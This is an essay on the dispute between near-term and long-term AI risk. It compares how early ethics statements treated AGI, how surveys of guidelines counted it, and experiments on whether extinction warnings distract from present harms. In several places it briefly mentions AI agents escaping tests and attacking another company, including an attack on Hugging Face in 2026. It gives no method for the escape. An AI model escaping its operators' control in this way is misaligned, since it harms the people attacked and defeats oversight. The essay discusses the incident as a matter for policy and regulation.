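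If present harms can lead to a catastrophe, for example by weakening democracies, longtermists have their own reasons to work on them, but only on those that carry this risk. When a bank's software wrongly refuses someone a loan, that person suffers even if the refusal never weakens a democracy.

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, blamed part of the dispute on the labels, which merge four dimensions: how capable the AI is, how far into the future its effects reach, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. The last adds to the three senses of "long-term" already described. Their example was Oren Etzioni, who argued against Bostrom by citing a survey in which few experts expected superintelligence soon. Bostrom's argument did not depend on superintelligence coming soon, and the two men really disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the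 problem now.

The labels can also lead people to overlook whole subjects, such as the lasting effect on privacy of today's systems that need large amounts of data. Prunkl and Whittlestone acknowledged some tension between working on the most extreme harms and working on the best-understood ones. Clearer terms would help people see what they disagree about, but wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

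Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, distinguished the evaluation of particular risks from the politics of risk. The distinction helps in assessing the claim that warnings of extinction benefit developers. If a company benefits from a warning, that is a reason to check the evidence for it, but it doesn't make the danger less likely. A company could also use a sound warning to gain influence over regulators.

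Stix and Maas (2021) made the most practical proposal, in *Bridging the Gap*. Charlotte Stix was coordinating the EU's expert group on AI while she worked on the paper. Stix and Maas borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, in which people adopt a policy together without agreeing on the reasons. They wrote that such agreements helped make the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible. These agreements suit urgent practical problems where nobody expects to settle the underlying dispute soon.

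In 2016 the White House claimed that nearly all near-term policies would be the same whether or not concerns about long-term risk were justified. Stix and Maas later made this claim only for selected policies, such as regulating military AI and countering disinformation. They also warned that an agreement on such policies may collapse when circumstances change, cut short a debate that would have produced a better policy, or be too vague to act on. As an example of vagueness, they contrasted the statement that "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development" with a certification scheme that has specific safety tests.

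### How far a law on incident reporting would satisfy both

Suppose a law requires companies to tell a regulator within three days when an AI system seriously harms someone or evades its operators' control. A bank would have to report software that wrongly refused hundreds of loans, and a laboratory would have to report agents that escaped from a test. Campaigners against discrimination would get evidence that companies might otherwise hide, and people worried about loss of control would learn of small failures before a large one. Both groups would also gain a regulator with trained staff and legal powers. Writers for Lawfare, a site on law and national security, argued more generally that many steps against short-term harms are also first steps towards regulating advanced systems.

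The two sides would disagree about the details. A law that covered only actual harm would apply to the bank but not to most escapes from tests, which may hurt nobody. Rejected borrowers would want the reports published so that they could sue, but a detailed account of how agents escaped might help someone repeat the escape.

They would disagree most about staff time. Suppose the regulator has ten investigators who each work 220 days a year, or 2,200 days in total. In a year it receives 900 reports of unfair decisions, which take two days each to investigate, and ten reports of escapes, which take 100 days each. Investigating them all would take 2,800 days, 600 more than the investigators have. The regulator would leave 300 unfair decisions uninvestigated if it started with the escapes, or six escapes if it started with the unfair decisions.

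The law would therefore let both sides put off setting priorities, but the regulator would have to set them every year. Legislators could instead give each kind of report its own budget, which would require them to argue about priorities in public.

### Experiments on what people worry about

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. Participants read five headlines with short opening texts on one of three topics, AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent across topics. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large an impact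 each would have, though not every experiment included all three ratings.

Headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows the effect of the same headlines on ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group.

| Study | Participants | Change in ratings of immediate harms |
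|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | Capability up 0.18 (5-point scale) |
| May 2024 | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | Impact down 0.42, likelihood up 0.36 (10-point scales) |
| June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | Capability up 0.12 (5-point scale); impact up 0.11, likelihood up 0.07 (10-point scales) |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests some results will look real by chance. After they corrected for this, only the February rise was statistically significant, although the fall in May came very close. That fall is the only sign of distraction, and it did not recur in the larger June study. Judging from the P value for June, the true effect on perceived impact probably lay between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4, so any distraction of this kind is likely to be small. In the June study, participants in every group also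 thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

The experiments provide much less evidence about budgets or legislative time. A participant can rate both dangers as very serious, but a minister can't spend the same money on both. Reading five headlines once is also very different from years of news coverage, and AlgorithmWatch was worried more about donors and officials than about the public. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but not as settling what happens to funding and regulatory attention. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes was more careful than the paper's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

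Campaigners have found that extinction is not a very effective message. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that warnings of extinction had not produced sustained public action, and that concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, people who fear extinction have a practical reason to talk about present harms too.

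### Evidence on money and laws

There is little evidence about funding. Loi and colleagues reported that Open Philanthropy had given $336 million to AI safety research, citing a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong. To show crowding out, they would also need to know how much went to work on present harms and what the foundation would have funded instead. Baum noted that, for people with a long-term ethical outlook, advanced AI competes for attention with nuclear war and global warming, not with near-term AI. If such a donor lost interest in superintelligence, a charity that investigates biased algorithms might not receive any more money.

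Crowding out is more plausible when one public body could do both kinds of work. The British AI Security Institute, for example, no longer focuses on bias, and in July 2025 it announced an international coalition to fund alignment research. This resembles what the critics describe, but it does not show that fear of extinction was why the institute moved away from bias. The "security" in the institute's name includes hacking and terrorism as well as loss of control.

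The critics have less support from legislation. The EU's AI Act covers both the most capable models and present harms such as social scoring, while the UK's 2023 white paper proposed no new law on either. Britain's lack of new law on present harms therefore seems to reflect a general reluctance to regulate, which both sides have reason to oppose.

Swoboda and colleagues cited a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, which found that Google searches about AI ethics had held steady or grown as warnings of extinction spread, and that AI ethics organisations were still receiving funding. Nobody appears to have published a comparable analysis for 2025 or 2026. A better test would be to track one budget, such as a regulator's staff hours, over several years and check whether work on discrimination shrank as work on advanced systems grew.

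### The labels now that some of the systems exist

*Worldwide AI ethics*, a review of 200 guidelines, classed misaligned AGI as a long-term concern because such technologies were "not yet a reality". It needed a mixed category for documents on subjects such as autonomous weapons and AI interference in democracy. Recent events are even harder to classify. The table applies Prunkl and Whittlestone's four dimensions to three cases.

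| | Racially biased sentencing software | The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 | A superintelligence that escapes control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Existing, narrow | Existing, among the most advanced | Far beyond existing systems |
| Time of impact | Now, with lasting effects | Now | Unknown |
| Certainty | Documented | Documented | Conjectural |
| Extremity | Severe for the people sentenced | Limited | Possibly extinction |

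The Hugging Face attack was a present harm, but it worries safety researchers largely because of what a more capable system could do if it behaved the same way. In 2021, Stix and Maas asked whether failures in existing systems are small-scale versions of later alignment problems. That possibility is more plausible after the attack, though the attack cannot show that a superintelligence would fail in the same way.

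Critics can no longer dismiss loss of control as pure speculation. Their point about limited resources still holds and may be stronger, because real incidents give officials a better reason to move staff away from work on bias. The neglect argument has become more urgent for anyone who thinks AGI could arrive within a few years, because preparing for it would take as long as before.

"Near-term" has also proved to be a poor label. Crawford wrote about racial bias in sentencing software in 2016, and in 2025 AlgorithmWatch was still investigating discrimination by algorithms. The label was accurate in that the harm had already begun, but it may have led people to expect the harm to end soon.

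## How the statements compare

The early statements were written years before AI agents broke out of a test and attacked another company. Many drew on the same small literature, but their answers to the six questions differ greatly. The table's British row covers the 2021 strategy, in which ministers first committed to act on AGI.

| Statement | Future system | Likelihood or date | Harm feared | Who must do what | Trigger | Checks and consequences |
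|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2016 | "General AI", defined | "Very unlikely" within 20 years | Loss of control, perhaps extinction | Officials monitor progress | Milestones, with no action attached | Reports to senior officials |
| IEEE, version 1, 2016 | AGI and superintelligence, with no threshold | None given | Unintended behaviour, resistance to shutdown | AI teams pursue five safety goals | Surprising performance, rapid self-improvement, failure of corrigibility | A review board that cannot stop a project |
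| Asilomar, 2017 | Superintelligence and self-improving systems, undefined | None given | Catastrophic or existential risks | Mostly unspecified | A design for self-improvement or self-replication | None |
| OpenAI, 2018 | AGI, defined by economic value | None given | A race that leaves no time for safety | OpenAI stops competing and helps a rival | A careful rival comes close to AGI first | OpenAI judges; no penalty |
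| EU experts, final text, 2019 | AGI and superintelligence, in a footnote | Uncertain | Not explained | Regular assessments by nobody in particular | None | None |
| OECD, 2019, and UNESCO, 2021 | Not named | None given | General safety risks | Developers manage risks; people keep responsibility | None | No outside check on developers |
| Beijing, 2019 | AGI and superintelligence, undefined | None given | "Potential risks" | Research "encouraged", by nobody in particular | None | None |
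| UK, 2021 | "Non-aligned" AGI | None given | Catastrophic risks | Government assesses long-term risk | None, but one six-month deadline | No promise to publish results |

Only the White House committee gave a date for its forecast. The IEEE committee, the Asilomar participants and OpenAI were the only ones to name an event that would trigger a duty, and none of them gave an outsider the power to enforce that duty.

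### Five treatments

The drafters dealt with AGI in five ways:

- setting the subject aside with reasons, as the White House committee and the House of Lords committee did;
- recommending study, as in the EU draft, the Beijing principles and the British strategy;
- stating conditions for development, as in the IEEE chapter and several Asilomar principles;
- making a conditional promise, which only OpenAI did;
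- silence, as in the OECD and UNESCO texts and Google's principles.

Some texts fit two categories. The White House committee did not want superintelligence to influence policy, but it did want research and monitoring. The EU experts first recommended studying the subject, then moved towards setting it aside without fully doing so.

The White House committee gave a forecast and an argument for setting AGI aside. Critics can check both, and the forecast looks less secure than it did. The OECD's drafters left AGI out of their principles and gave no reason in the text. That makes their choice harder to criticise, and it also meant that governments could add a clause on overriding dangerous systems in 2024 without retracting anything.

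The condition in Asilomar's Principle 22 applies to anyone who builds a self-improving system, so no particular company has to explain whether it complies. OpenAI's promise applies only to OpenAI, so campaigners could ask the company in 2026 whether it still stood by the promise. The promise would do nothing about a reckless rival, which Principle 22 nominally covers.

### What explains the differences

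The type of author does not fully explain which statements mention AGI. Google and OpenAI both published principles in 2018, but only OpenAI's mention AGI. The IEEE published a chapter on AGI in 2016 and left it out in 2019. The type of author does limit the duties a statement can contain, because only a competitor can promise to stop competing and only a government can order its own departments to assess a risk.

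The length of a statement doesn't explain much about how far it covers AGI. In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff (2019) counted 441 words in the OpenAI Charter, which is largely about AGI, and 108,092 in the first edition of the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, which has no chapter on it.

The number of parties who had to agree better explains which statements discussed AGI. Suppose that each party has a 5 per cent chance of refusing a sentence about AGI, independently of the others, and that one refusal removes it. The sentence would remain 77 per cent of the time with a committee of five, about 7 per cent of the time with a group of 52, and about once in 20,000 attempts with a conference of 193 governments. The statements roughly follow this order, from OpenAI and the IEEE committee at one end to UNESCO at the other.

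Google and the Bletchley Declaration do not fit this pattern. Google needed no one else's approval and still left AGI out, so having few vetoes makes a passage on AGI possible but does not guarantee one. The Bletchley Declaration needed the agreement of 28 countries and the EU, yet it warns of "catastrophic" harm. On the same assumptions, including a 5 per cent chance that each party would refuse, such a sentence would have had a 23 per cent chance of surviving. But if recent events and the less contested term "frontier AI" cut each party's chance of refusing to 1 per cent, the sentence would have had a 75 per cent chance.

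The calculation also leaves out bargaining. Two members of the EU group reportedly threatened to withdraw over the passage on AGI, and the group weakened the passage instead of deleting it. When drafters disagree, they may therefore keep a subject in the text but remove the explanation of it and any duty attached to it.

Another possible explanation is that people who worked on AGI helped draft some of the statements. They helped draft the IEEE chapter, the Asilomar principles and the Charter, which are also the three texts with triggers. But the OECD's expert group included people from OpenAI and DeepMind, and its text has no trigger. The EU group included Jaan Tallinn and still produced only a footnote on the subject. Involving such people seems close to necessary for a detailed passage, but it is not enough.

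Among statements published before ChatGPT, the date explains little about how they treated AGI or superintelligence. The OECD and Beijing principles came out three days apart, and only the Beijing principles named AGI. The date matters much more after ChatGPT, because governments that had shown little interest in advanced AI began to sign warnings about it.

The most plausible account, which combines two of these explanations, is that someone involved in the drafting had to want a passage on AGI and nobody with a veto could object too strongly. Eight cases can't prove this, especially because most of the texts that AGI researchers helped write also needed few people's consent. A better test would compare the drafting records of several texts that had the same number of people with a veto but different drafters.

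### What the surveys could detect

Most of these eight cases stand out for discussing AGI, so they are not a fair sample of early guidelines. Several researchers surveyed the guidelines more broadly, but their methods were mostly poor at detecting discussion of AGI.

Of the surveys, *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018) looked most directly for AGI and superintelligence, which it treated as one of ten topics to check for in 27 sets of principles. Yi Zeng later led the drafting of the Beijing principles. Zeng, Lu and Huangfu chose keywords for each topic by hand, then added related words using word2vec. Word2vec represents each word as a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. They ranked the candidates by similarity and stopped at the first word whose meaning was obviously different. They counted a text as covering a topic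 if it contained any of the topic's words, even once.

Zeng and colleagues found that most of the principles did not cover AGI or superintelligence. Their method could detect the subject only crudely. It would count a sentence as coverage even if the sentence dismissed superintelligence, and would probably miss a rule about "machines that outperform people at every task". Their sample also included only the general principles from the IEEE's second version, so it left out the chapter on AGI.

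Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines*, studied a larger sample of 84 documents. They searched online collections, Google and the documents' own references until 23 April 2019, a month before the OECD and Beijing principles appeared. One researcher tagged every relevant passage, and two then grouped the tags on ethical principles into 11 categories. Transparency was the most common, in 73 documents, and solidarity the least common, in six. None of the categories is about AGI or existential risk.

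That absence does not mean the subject was missing from the documents. At least eight of the 84 mention machines that match or surpass people:

- the White House report and the research plan issued with it;
- the IEEE's second version;
- the Asilomar principles;
- the OpenAI Charter;
- the EU guidelines;
- the House of Lords report;
- the European Parliament's report on robotics.

AGI therefore appeared in more documents than solidarity did, although some mention it only to play it down. AGI got no category of its own because the researchers drew on the ethics literature to group their tags, and AGI is a type of system, not an ethical principle. Jobin and colleagues cited the OpenAI Charter under "beneficence", for its promises to limit concentrations of power and conflicts of interest, but their results do not show that the Charter was about AGI. They also found that harm in the guidelines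 mostly meant discrimination, loss of privacy or bodily injury.

Hagendorff made the stronger claim, wrongly, that the guidelines he reviewed did not discuss AGI. He searched six databases for guidelines that tried to cover AI ethics as a whole, and left out those with a purely national scope, such as the House of Lords report. In the first version of his paper, he wrote that none of his 21 guidelines discussed a malevolent AGI or existential threats. In the published version, which covered 22 guidelines, Hagendorff (2020) wrote that AGI "is not discussed in the guidelines". He thought this omission could be justified because the technology was "purely speculative".

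Hagendorff's sample covered seven of the eight cases here, all but the British one, and six of those seven mention AGI or superintelligence. His coding rule cannot explain the mistake, because he counted an issue if at least one paragraph discussed it, or if a very short text mentioned it briefly. The White House report has about a page on General AI, the IEEE's first version has a chapter, and the Asilomar principles mention existential risk. But the table in the first version of Hagendorff's paper has rows for 22 issues and none for AGI, so filling it in would not have exposed the error. The OpenAI Charter got the lowest score in that table, with four issues, partly because the table had no row for the charter's main subject.

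He suggested that AGI was missing because computer scientists, not philosophers, had written most of the guidelines, and because "real" experts found strong AI rather absurd. OpenAI is evidence against this, since it was a laboratory full of computer scientists. In the same passage of the published version, he accepted that significant parts of the AI community considered AGI and its dangers likely. He added that guidelines could discuss prohibiting some lines of research. The Future of Life Institute proposed such a prohibition for superintelligence five years later.

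*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld et al., 2020) handled the subject better. It examined 36 documents, chosen for their variety, and grouped 47 principles under eight themes. One principle was consideration of long-term effects, and the paper described the Beijing clause on AGI and superintelligence under it. This category can include statements about AGI, but it would also include a text on the lasting social effects of existing software, so the number of documents in it does not show how many discuss AGI.

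*Worldwide AI ethics*, a later survey that built on the work of Jobin and colleagues, did cover misaligned AGI but combined this with the question of timing. The production of AI ethics guidelines has recently slowed, according to *AI Ethics Guidelines*, an article published in January 2026, so another survey would probably find fewer new texts to add.

Together, the surveys support the view that most early guidelines left AGI out, but not that all of them did, and they are poor evidence of how many mentioned it. To count them, researchers would have to reread the documents with a category for AGI and record whether each one that mentioned it dismissed the subject, recommended research or imposed a duty.

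### Copying and common sources

The surveys count documents, so they overstate agreement if some drafters copied others. The 84 documents include two versions of the IEEE's guide and three reports by the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York. Hagendorff left out one book on ethical guidelines because, he wrote, it merely repeated the Asilomar principles.

Similar wording alone doesn't prove copying, because two drafters may have used the same older source. The IEEE committee and the Asilomar participants shared a principle on superintelligence, and both groups included the same member of the Future of Life Institute, but both could have taken the principle from Bostrom. The White House and the IEEE both drew on "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", so their shared examples aren't evidence that either influenced the other.

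The Beijing clause is a much clearer case of borrowing. In their December 2018 survey, Zeng and colleagues recommended "long-term strategic design" for AGI and superintelligence, and wrote that "long-term planning" would allow people to prepare for potential risks. The Beijing principles, for which Zeng was also responsible, appeared five months later with a clause headed "Long-term Planning" that calls for "strategic designs".

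The survey is also better evidence of why the clause exists than anything Zeng said after ChatGPT's release. He and his colleagues had compared other people's principles, found that most did not cover AGI, and proposed to fill the gap. They also wanted principles that treated people and future AI as "cognitive living systems", an idea that reappeared in his institute's 2023 text. A research centre under the science ministry supported the survey, but the idea more likely reached the national principles through Zeng's seat on the ministry's expert committee.

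The EU's AI Act probably took its phrase about "unintended issues of control" from the Bletchley Declaration. The full phrase is ten words long and too awkward for two groups of drafters to have invented separately, and the Declaration came first. The shared wording doesn't show why lawmakers included the risk, and they may have had reasons other than the Declaration.

Some statements openly borrow from others. *A Framework for Ethical AI at the United Nations* (2021) drew its principles from ten named sources, including six of the eight cases here (the White House, IEEE, Asilomar, EU, OECD and Beijing texts). It justified this on the ground that similar ideas run through all the frameworks. Combining sources this way is sensible for finding common ground, but it works against a subject like AGI. If a drafter keeps only ideas that appear in at least half of the sources, a warning found in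 three out of ten will be dropped, however good the argument for it. Over several rounds of drafting, this could make a subject look less accepted than it is.

### Which wording gained force

Few principles of any kind became binding. *Politics by Automatic Means?*, a critique of AI ethics in the workplace, cites an AlgorithmWatch inventory of 173 sets of principles. AlgorithmWatch classed eight as binding agreements, 44 as voluntary commitments and 115 as recommendations, which leaves six unaccounted for.

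A voluntary statement could still matter if it changed what people did. Hagendorff describes an experiment in which McNamara and colleagues presented 63 students and 105 professional software developers with 11 ethical decisions from their field. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the answers of people who had seen a professional code of ethics and those who had not. The experiment tested a quick reading of a general code, so it is weak evidence about a company that builds a principle into its procedures. But it gives some reason not to expect much from a principle that simply asks researchers to be careful.

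Definitions were the easiest thing to put into law. Legislators must say what a law covers before they can impose duties, and dozens of governments had already accepted the OECD's definition of AI. The definition imposed no duties, which probably made it easier to agree on.

Later documents also repeated harms that earlier ones had named. Loss of control, for example, appears in the Bletchley Declaration and later in the EU's rules. Companies' capability thresholds have added numbers and tests to triggers. There is no evidence that the companies got the idea of setting limits in advance from the IEEE committee, and people who manage other dangerous technologies also do this.

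The wording that gained force mostly deals with facts outsiders can check today, such as how much computing power a company used, whether it tested a model, and what the tests found. Outsiders would find it much harder to check whether a system is AGI or whether a rival deserves OpenAI's help.

The clauses about the purpose of advanced AI have changed least. The OpenAI Charter and Principle 23 of the Asilomar AI Principles both call for advanced AI to benefit all humanity, and companies still use similar language. A regulator could hardly enforce that language without a way to measure benefit.
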